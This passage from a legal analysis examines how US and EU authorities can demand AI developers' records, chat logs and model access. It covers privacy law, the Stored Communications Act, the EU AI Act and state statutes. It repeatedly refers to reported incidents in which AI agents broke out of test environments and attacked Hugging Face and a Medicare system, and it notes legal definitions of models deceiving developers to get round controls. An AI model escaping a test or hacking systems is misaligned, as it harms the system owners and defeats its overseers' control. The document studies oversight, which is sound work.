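Kagan compared the location data to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them. Chatbot conversations fit easily into that list. But the case concerned location, and the ACLU of Massachusetts, which welcomed Kagan's comparison, warned that it isn't yet binding law. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal ruling on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories.

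The government could argue that typing a prompt is much more deliberate than carrying a phone. In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order for ChatGPT logs in the copyright case, reasoning that users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, according to National Law Review. A month later, Judge Jed Rakoff held that legal privilege did not protect Bradley Heppner's conversations with Claude. One reason was that Anthropic's privacy policy left users with no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, according to Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026). But Stein was deciding what one party to a lawsuit must disclose to the other, Rakoff was deciding whether a conversation counted as legal advice, and both ruled before *Chatrie*.

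People write emails deliberately, as they do chatbot prompts, but a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that police need a warrant to get the contents of emails from a provider. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) argue in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* that *Warshak* protects prompts more directly than *Chatrie* does. They seem right, and most courts would probably now protect an ordinary private conversation with a chatbot. Lawyers on a panel summarised in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* pointed out that a user who connects several outside tools would have a weaker claim, because more companies may see the data.

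*Chatrie* leaves open whether a regulator also needs a warrant. Kagan stated the warrant rule for searches for evidence of a crime. The FTC could argue that its investigations are civil and that a company can challenge a demand in court before complying. But the chance to go to court protects the company, while the privacy at stake belongs to users who may never hear of the demand. In *Carpenter*, the Court noted that it had never let the government subpoena third-party records in which the suspect had a reasonable expectation of privacy.

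The company may not be able to make this argument for its users. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, and in 2017 a federal judge ruled that Microsoft could not assert its customers' rights when it challenged secrecy orders. A developer therefore has a stronger argument if a statute forbids it to disclose the conversations.

### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act partly because it feared that the Constitution would not protect messages held by computer companies. The Act covers electronic communication services, which let people send or receive messages, as email companies do, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. Both may reveal the contents of users' communications only under listed exceptions, such as the user's consent or a life-threatening emergency.

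For the government, the Act sets out what officials need for each kind of record:

| Record | What officials need under the text |
|---|---|
| Messages an electronic communication service has stored for 180 days or less | A warrant |
| Older messages, and contents that a remote computing service holds for a user | A warrant, or a subpoena or court order with notice to the user |
| Name, address, payment details and connection times | A subpoena |
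| Most other account records | A warrant, or a court order based on specific facts in a criminal investigation |

McCutcheon (2024) calls this framework outdated because it protects old messages less than new ones. *Warshak* held that the Constitution forbids the government from obtaining the contents of messages with only a subpoena or this kind of order. The ruling binds federal courts in only four states, but large providers generally require a warrant everywhere.

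This is a serious problem for regulators because the FTC can't apply for a criminal search warrant. It can use a subpoena to find out who holds an account, but in practice it has to get the messages from the user. In 2013, the Securities and Exchange Commission complained to Congress about the same problem. In 2016, the House of Representatives voted 419–0 for a bill that would have required warrants for all contents, but the Senate did not pass it.

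An agency can't avoid the Stored Communications Act by relying on a broader power in another statute. When a specific ban conflicts with a general grant of power, judges usually apply the ban, and they seldom find that a general statute repealed a specific one without mentioning it. In *FTC v. Netscape* (2000), the FTC had already sued and used a pretrial discovery subpoena to ask an email provider who held certain accounts. The Act allowed disclosure in response to an administrative, grand jury or trial subpoena, and the judge held that the FTC's subpoena was none of these. The FTC lost even though it wanted only the account holders' identities, which the Act protects less than the contents of their messages.

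#### Is a chatbot company covered?

Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, thinks the Act covers chatbot companies and that both prompts and replies count as contents of communications. Courts have treated exchanges between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though a computer answers. She also points out that a federal agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI, but concedes that he may have copied a standard form.

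However, OpenAI is not necessarily a provider simply because a prompt is a communication. In a 2005 case about JetBlue, a federal judge held that an airline did not become an electronic communication service just by letting customers book through its website. A developer could answer that JetBlue sold flights, whereas a chatbot's replies are the service itself. It could also claim to be a remote computing service, because it processes the user's text and stores the result.

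The second claim depends on a condition in the Act (text at Justia). The ban protects contents that a remote computing service holds "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" and isn't authorised to access for other purposes. Many developers use consumers' conversations to train new models unless the user objects. In 2024, the California Court of Appeal held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they could use customers' content for their own business. Under that reasoning, conversations in an ordinary ChatGPT account might have no protection, while those in a business account whose contract forbids training would have a better claim to it.

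The California Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling in September 2024, according to GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, and had apparently not decided the case by July 2026. The EFF, a digital-rights group, urged it to reverse. If the ruling stands and other courts follow it, the Act would not stop an agency from demanding conversations or a developer from handing them over voluntarily. That would be an odd result for a statute meant to reassure people about storing their messages with computer companies, so the broader reading of the Act seems better, although a judge adopting it would have to account for the word "solely" in the text.

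Coverage also has a drawback for users. Pervaiz (2026) notes that the same definitions help determine which companies are subject to section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government make providers help collect foreigners' communications. A developer that claims to be a provider may protect its users from an FTC subpoena but become subject to intelligence directives.

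### The warrants so far

Investigators have mostly asked for one person's conversations at a time. In the child-safety case mentioned earlier, the suspect told an undercover officer that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The September 2025 warrant identified the account by that prompt, another prompt and ChatGPT's replies, and required OpenAI to supply the user's name, connection records and other identifying details for April 2025. Pfefferkorn reports that the FBI has also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok.

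In June 2026, a securities-fraud defendant named Kim asked a New York judge to quash a warrant for his ChatGPT records, arguing that the warrant was too broad and would reveal his communications with his lawyer. Judge Lorna Schofield told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled, according to Inner City Press (2026). She then refused to quash the warrant, but Suarez and Mieczkowski note that she let Kim claim privilege over particular items later.

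OpenAI's published policy is to disclose users' content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI's policy is vaguer and mentions subpoenas. A policy like OpenAI's can't create a legal right, but it makes officials go to a judge if they want users' conversations.

A warrant wouldn't make a demand for everyone's conversations lawful, because it has to describe particular things and rest on probable cause to believe that they contain evidence of a crime. In *United States v. Smith* (2024), a federal appeals court found that a warrant like the one in *Chatrie* was an unconstitutional general warrant. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court left that question to the lower court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that the police had first sought further data on all 19 users and narrowed their request only because Google insisted. Officials who wanted three months of every user's chats would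 have far less to show a judge than those police did, since they would have no crime scene to connect to the request.

### Trade secrets

A developer will often say that its test methods and training settings are trade secrets. The objection seldom prevents an agency from getting the records, but it can limit what the agency does with them.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the pesticide maker Monsanto had given the EPA health and safety data to register its products. The agency could use the data to assess competitors' products and could publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Disclosure could be a taking only for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute promised confidentiality. Even then, Monsanto could seek compensation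 but could not get a court order to stop the disclosure.

An agency that kept a developer's data confidential would therefore have a good defence against a takings claim. If it planned to publish the data, it might argue that the developer had accepted publication as a condition of doing business. That argument worked against Monsanto partly because registration was a valuable government benefit. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins, an ordinary product, as a similar benefit. A developer that needs no licence to release its model could rely on *Horne*.

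The practical risk of an inspection is that the records leak. A federal employee who discloses trade secrets without authority commits a crime, but prosecution wouldn't make the information secret again. Compensation would also do little for the public if the leaked file explained how to get a model to help with a biological weapon. Officials can reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive material on the company's premises, as METR did, and taking away only their notes.

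### Privilege over an incident investigation

Companies often bring in lawyers soon after a security failure, and the lawyers hire technical experts to investigate. If an agency later demands the resulting report, the company may claim attorney–client privilege or work-product protection. Attorney–client privilege is the American counterpart of the protection for legal advice in *Morgan Grenfell*, and work-product protection covers material prepared because of expected litigation.

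The Supreme Court applied both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection to a general statutory power in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A drug company's lawyers had questioned managers about suspected bribes to foreign officials, and the IRS issued a summons for their replies. The Court protected the replies because nothing in the tax statute suggested that Congress meant to override the usual privileges. The protection didn't cover the underlying facts, so the IRS could still ask the managers what had happened.

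A lawyer's involvement doesn't make every report privileged. After hackers stole the data of about 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, the bank's lawyers arranged for the security firm Mandiant to investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing it. Mandiant had already been working for the bank and would have written a similar report without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant.

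After the Hugging Face incident, these rules would protect OpenAI's legal advice but not the agents' logs, much as the British rule would. An engineer's report on the cause would be harder to classify, but it probably isn't privileged if OpenAI needed it to repair its systems. A developer that voluntarily shows a privileged report to one agency also risks losing the privilege against everyone else, since most federal appeals courts don't let a company waive it selectively. That risk could make lawyers cautious about the kind of cooperation the White House wants.

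### Are safety reports compelled speech?

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak. A developer could claim that an order to write a safety report violates that right, particularly if the order requires the developer to describe its own product as dangerous.

The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024). California had required online businesses to write reports assessing how their services might harm children, and to give the reports to the attorney general on request. The state pointed out that the reports would stay confidential, but the court found that the First Amendment still applied and that the state was probably violating it by requiring companies to give opinions on a disputed subject.

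The compelled-speech objection is much weaker against a demand for existing files. A company that hands over a test score isn't endorsing any opinion, and businesses have long had to give the government facts about taxes, accidents and the side effects of drugs. Courts also give states considerable room to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. An agency would be wise to ask which tests a developer ran, what the results were and what the developer changed afterwards, because a demand for its opinion on whether the model threatens humanity would be easier to challenge.

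*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The paper considers whether the government could stop a developer from releasing a model or publishing research. A confidential demand for records doesn't prevent either, so the paper's analysis would do little to help a developer challenge one.

### Where the limits fall on the four demands

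Few of these limits would stop the demand for records of the incident. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were running OpenAI's own test, so their messages to one another were not customers' communications. Some logs may contain credentials or files taken from Hugging Face users, and an agency should have OpenAI remove these unless the agency needs them. If an agent had instead been working for a customer when it broke into a system, its logs would include the customer's instructions, and the agency might need a warrant or the customer's consent to get them.

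The evaluation demand also involves few outsiders. The developer could ask for secure handling and withhold its lawyers' advice. An agency that demanded existing evaluation results would avoid most of the problems California had in *NetChoice*.

A demand for users' conversations faces almost all of these obstacles. The Fourth Amendment probably protects the users, and the Stored Communications Act probably binds the company. A civil regulator can't get a warrant, and a prosecutor can seek one but couldn't describe a particular crime or suspect in this case. Congress could amend the Act, but that wouldn't remove the constitutional problem.

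Removing names from chat logs would give an agency only limited help in obtaining them. The agency might cite Judge Stein's order in the copyright case. OpenAI had wanted to search the 20 million anonymised logs and supply only the relevant conversations, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reported, but Stein thought the limited sample, the removal of personal details and a confidentiality order protected users well enough. In March, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce tens of millions more logs, according to Schliep (2026), in *OpenAI Must Produce Chat Logs, Exec Diary In Copyright MDL*. But the Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict private litigants as it does officials, and the Act has no general exception for anonymised contents. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* argues that the Act probably prevents even civil litigants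 from subpoenaing chats from an AI provider.

Besides testing the chatbot or demanding statistics, an agency could ask complainants and volunteers for their own conversations with it. These would not cover everything users do, but the agency could start without a court fight over the privacy of millions of other users.

The continuous demand raises different issues for each of the two kinds of log. Deployment logs contain users' conversations, so officials who watched them live would probably be intercepting communications under the federal wiretapping law. An interception order requires probable cause of a listed crime, lasts at most 30 days unless renewed, and must limit the collection of irrelevant conversations. No judge could therefore approve one for all of a chatbot's users. The government could ask the developer to remove everything the users and the model wrote, but the remaining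 feed would show little about what the model was doing.

A feed of training logs would raise fewer legal problems because the logs may contain no live conversations. But a court could give the company only one chance at the review that *Patel* requires, before the feed began, when most of the records would not yet exist, as in *Clapper*. The government would also have to protect a growing store of trade secrets.

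Los Angeles did obtain something similar by requiring electric-scooter companies to send it the location of every scooter in near real time. In *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022), the Ninth Circuit rejected a rider's Fourth Amendment claim, mainly because he had voluntarily given his location to the company. *Chatrie* puts that reasoning in doubt. The live feed was also a condition of the city permit that the companies needed to operate. No federal agency issues a comparable permit to companies that train models in their own data centres.

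## What AI-specific statutes add

An agency that relies on a general power must connect each demand for records to the purpose of that power, such as defence production or consumer protection. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, removes much of that difficulty because supervising AI models is one of its purposes. A few American states have also passed laws specifically for frontier developers, but these mostly require companies to publish and report information, and give officials little or no right to inspect the underlying records.

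### Requests and evaluations in the EU

The AI Act imposes duties on any company that puts a general-purpose model, one able to do many different tasks, on the European market. Article 53 requires technical documentation and a public summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and record and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold that BIS proposed in 2024.

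These duties may matter as much for access as any power to demand documents, because officials can't read a test report that nobody wrote. Article 91 lets the European Commission request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The Commission must state the purpose, what it wants and a deadline, but it doesn't need to suspect a breach. It can send a request only to the provider or its representative, whereas the FTC could also send a civil investigative demand to a cloud company or METR.

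Under Article 101, a provider risks a fine if it doesn't respond or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI, examine the model itself, not just documents. The office may do so if a company's answers under Article 91 are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. Outside experts can carry out the evaluation on its behalf.

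The kind of access matters, as METR found when it could not run the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. In July, the European Commission set out the details of the access officials can get in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Officials may ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and a way to inspect or change the model's internal state as it runs. They may have "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". They can also make the provider switch off any logging that would show what they did, which stops it from learning the tests and preparing for them next time.

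A developer might object that Article 92 doesn't mention weights, only programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An implementing regulation can fill in the details of an EU law but can't add powers to it. The Commission could probably defend examining the weights on the company's own servers, because that is a technical means of access to the model. It would have more trouble defending a demand for a copy to take away.

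The same regulation mentions "real or near real-time information" sent through programming interfaces, and requires the Commission to define how and for how long a company must share it. This is the closest the EU rules come to the continuous demand. But the provision covers only how information is sent and adds no new ground for demanding it, so the Commission would still have to show that it needed a live feed to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. It would also have to set an end date.

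The Act gives less support to a demand for users' conversations. Providers must monitor how people use their most capable models, but the Commission can usually check this from a description of the monitoring, some statistics and a sample. EU data-protection law still applies to the conversations.

Companies get safeguards that most general powers don't provide. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It must keep business secrets confidential, and if it must show sensitive files to a company under investigation, it normally shows the unredacted versions only to named outside lawyers and experts. When it appoints an expert to evaluate a model, it must consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. That could make it harder to appoint groups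 like METR, which know the models best because they have worked with the companies.

### The first requests

The Commission could not enforce these rules against model providers until August 2, 2026. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new cyber-security model, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no power to compel anyone, had already tested Mythos.

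The Commission used its powers soon after they took effect, sending two sets of requests in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and post-release monitoring. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission did not publish a list of recipients.

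Accounts of the next step differ. On October 14, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that these requests concerned the summer's incidents and that officials had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. But the subjects Virkkunen listed match those of the August requests. On November 9, she told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents on November 6 (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). The questions covered how many incidents had occurred, which of them were in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed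 since.

Both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). But Virkkunen said she lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported her saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

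A reporting duty helps only once the company knows about an incident. OpenAI did not identify the Medicare breach until almost two months after it happened, so even if the law had required immediate notice, Australia would have learned of the breach in August at the earliest. A duty to monitor agents during tests would have helped more, because it would have helped both the company and the government learn of the breach sooner.

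In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore used Article 91 but apparently not Article 92. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it also wants to be able to test models itself and is building secure facilities to do so.

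### Models that escape from a test

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the AI Act does not apply to the incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this covers an agent that breaks out of a laboratory test. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

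That reply has little support in the text, because Article 2 depends on whether the company has put the model on the market, and a company doesn't do that when its model escapes. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its test inside one.

The Commission has better arguments. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype both took part in the Hugging Face attack, as Spencer Fane noted. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6 in late June. If European customers had access to Sol by the time of the attack, the Commission can ask for the logs to check whether OpenAI had assessed and reduced that model's risks. OpenAI might answer that it tested a version with fewer safeguards than the one customers received, but that version's behavior is still evidence of the model's capabilities.

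The prototype is a harder case. Article 55 requires providers to consider risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the Act makes them notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold. Both rules suggest that supervision starts before release. Bloomberg's sources similarly thought the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But a company that never meant to sell the prototype in Europe could reasonably argue that the Commission had no right to its test results.

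The evaluation demand therefore has a clear basis in the EU for a model already on sale, and probably for one the developer is about to release there. The basis is much less certain for a model that stays inside the company. That gap is smaller than those in most general statutes, but it affects the records governments most wanted after July.

### Reports and audits in American states

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, after amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

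| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records covered | Technical documentation, test results, incident records and other information needed to check compliance; the model itself | A published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports, and summaries of risks from models used internally | A published safety framework, reports on new models and incident reports |
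| Trigger | A Commission request; a serious incident | A new model; a regular schedule; a "critical safety incident", normally within 15 days | Much the same, but within 72 hours for an incident |
| Who sees them | The AI Office and its experts; the public sees the training-data summary | The public sees the framework and model reports; the state's emergency office receives the rest | The public sees the framework and model reports; a new state office receives incident reports |
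| Retention | A non-EU provider's representative keeps technical documentation for ten years | Five years for the unredacted versions of published documents | Similar to California |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect business secrets | Developers may redact trade secrets and security details; incident reports are exempt from public-records requests | Developers may redact on similar grounds |
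| Maximum sanction | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under the two American laws, officials receive accounts written by developers. California's emergency office receives a summary of the risks a company found in its internal models, including unreleased ones, but SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the test results behind the summary. New York's office has no power comparable to the Commission's power to examine a model.

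SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident leaves another gap. It covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI incident of the year, hurt nobody physically. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that either condition was not met, so the law might not have required it to report the attack.

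California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI's files. The state's AI statute, SB 53, contains no power to inspect records, so the subpoena must have rested on other law. But SB 53 can make such a subpoena more useful, because an investigator can compare a company's published framework with its internal logs and ask for unredacted documents that the statute requires the company to keep.

Illinois's SB 315 relies on private audits as well as publication. An auditor can read logs that the state can't, and may understand them better. But the developer hires the auditor, and officials see the auditor's conclusions but not the evidence behind them. The White House Accord has the same weakness. A legislature could largely fix this by making auditors keep their working papers and hand them to a named agency on request.

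### Bills in Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released for comment on June 4, 2026. According to Spencer Fane, it would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report on their models, have outsiders verify their claims and protect employees who raise concerns. It would also block state laws on frontier AI safety for three years. At the end of August, it was still a draft and had not been formally introduced.

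That last provision could leave governments with less information than they have now. If Congress replaced the state laws with another requirement to publish reports, officials would gain no right to inspect developers' files and could lose the incident reports that the states require. Much would also depend on whether the final wording left attorneys general free to use their ordinary subpoena powers.

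Members of Congress have also proposed narrower bills. According to De Mooy, the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. Members introduced two others over the summer, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress called early attempts at rules for restricting dangerous models. None of these bills is known to have become law, and any that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse.

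### The case for a specific statute

The argument for a new law has four premises:

1. A general power serves a purpose other than AI safety, so it reaches only the records that serve that purpose.
2. Officials can't rely on such a power to make companies create the records they need.
3. General statutes lack safeguards suited to dangerous test results or private conversations.
4. An agency that stretches a general power will end up in court, or will avoid court by putting private pressure on companies.

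The conclusion is that a legislature should define the records, the agency and the limits itself.

The Institute for Law & AI concluded that existing powers could not support a full licensing system, and it thought presidents should hardly ever create something so important without Congress. But it also found that existing statutes could support part of such a system, and licensing goes much further than inspecting records. Its analysis therefore supports the first premise only for the most ambitious demands. The government can already obtain some test results under the Defense Production Act, and after an intrusion the FTC or a prosecutor will usually have a plausible reason to ask for logs.

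The second premise is too strong. Section 705 lets the President require record-keeping, section 6(b) lets the FTC demand new reports, and Ofcom can make a company run a test. But these powers don't specify in advance which tests every developer must run or how long it must keep the logs. That gap is probably the best argument for an AI-specific statute, because an agency that sends its first demand after an incident may find that the company never recorded what the agency needs.

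The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to come with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. De Mooy also wants written reasons and annual statistics. She points out that the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, which it could do because no statute required publication. Both were writing about control over releases rather than access to files. Their argument against secrecy applies best to file access, since a company can't easily challenge a demand without knowing the rules for making one.

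The general statutes do include some safeguards. Section 705 makes unauthorised disclosure a crime, and a judge can narrow an FTC demand before the company complies, but these safeguards do little for users. A statute that required notice to users, or limited officials to samples, would add protections that most companies have little reason to fight for.

The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. Officials used export controls against Anthropic in June and obtained continuing access to its models without testing their legal theory in court. A specific statute might have made this use of export controls unnecessary. But it wouldn't end litigation, as the European argument over escaped models suggests. An American statute would also have to satisfy the First and Fourth Amendments, and a company could still claim that a particular demand was retaliation.

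### The case against one

Opponents of a new law can accept that general powers have gaps and still think the law would make things worse. California, the FTC and the European Commission all demanded records from OpenAI within a few months of the Hugging Face attack, and two of the three used powers older than any frontier model. Opponents can therefore argue that, for a known intrusion, a new statute might add little except another agency's request for the same logs.

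That reply works only after somebody has noticed an intrusion, so it doesn't help an agency that wants to know what an unreleased model can do.

Ball and Frazier would rely on agreements for that, since the leading companies were already letting CAISI test their models. An agreement needs no vote in Congress, and officials can change it when the technology changes. Britain's early access to Mythos is good evidence for this view. Ball and Frazier added that officials would have to protect what they learned as carefully as they protect private researchers' reports of software flaws, because otherwise companies would stop cooperating.

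But a company can also stop cooperating with a voluntary system because it is behind a competitor or has found something embarrassing. Agreements also tend to cover what the developer expects officials to find, as OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for METR did. Ball and Frazier saw a voluntary system partly as a way for companies to keep a mandatory one "off the table". If so, it works partly because a statute is possible, and it might work less well if Congress ruled one out.

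A statute can also impose the wrong duties. Most of these laws and drafts use the amount of computing in training to decide which models they cover. De Mooy, who favours binding rules, points out that better methods let developers get the same performance from less computing, that companies can plan a training run to stay below the threshold, and that cheap adjustments after training can change what a model does. She also notes that the laws regulate one model at a time, while some of the danger comes from many agents working together. The July attack is an example of this danger.

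Legislatures can partly keep thresholds current by letting an agency update them, as the EU does, but that returns some of the important decisions to officials. A duty that depends on conduct, such as keeping the logs of any agent that gets out of a test environment, would go out of date more slowly than a numerical threshold.

Loesel (2026) raises the objection about political control in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022, and the next year it required security assessments for public AI services. Regulators then started withholding approval until they were satisfied with what a model would and wouldn't say, which turned the register into a licensing system. Loesel fears that an American review would develop the same way,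 with one administration asking about cyber-weapons and a later one asking why a model disagrees with federal policy.

He was writing about review before release, where the government can keep a product off the market. A right to read test results doesn't include that power, but legislatures often grant both. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand a developer's files, restrict or recall its model, and, in an urgent case, block the model from the market on a provisional finding that the developer broke the rules. A company that receives an information request from such a body therefore has good reason to consider the risk of those measures when it responds.

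The danger also remains if the law stays unchanged. This summer the administration gained influence over the release of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without any statute written for the purpose, and courts had no published rules for judging that influence.

Some developers support legislation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before California passed it, and OpenAI told Australia's parliamentary inquiry in October that it supported mandatory incident reporting. Large companies can take these positions more easily because they already employ people who write such reports. Neither position implies support for letting officials read a company's logs at will.

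Congress could address much of Loesel's concern by giving the power to inspect records to an agency with no authority over releases. The agency would then have to take its evidence to a court or another department before anyone could stop a dangerous model, which would delay action in an emergency.
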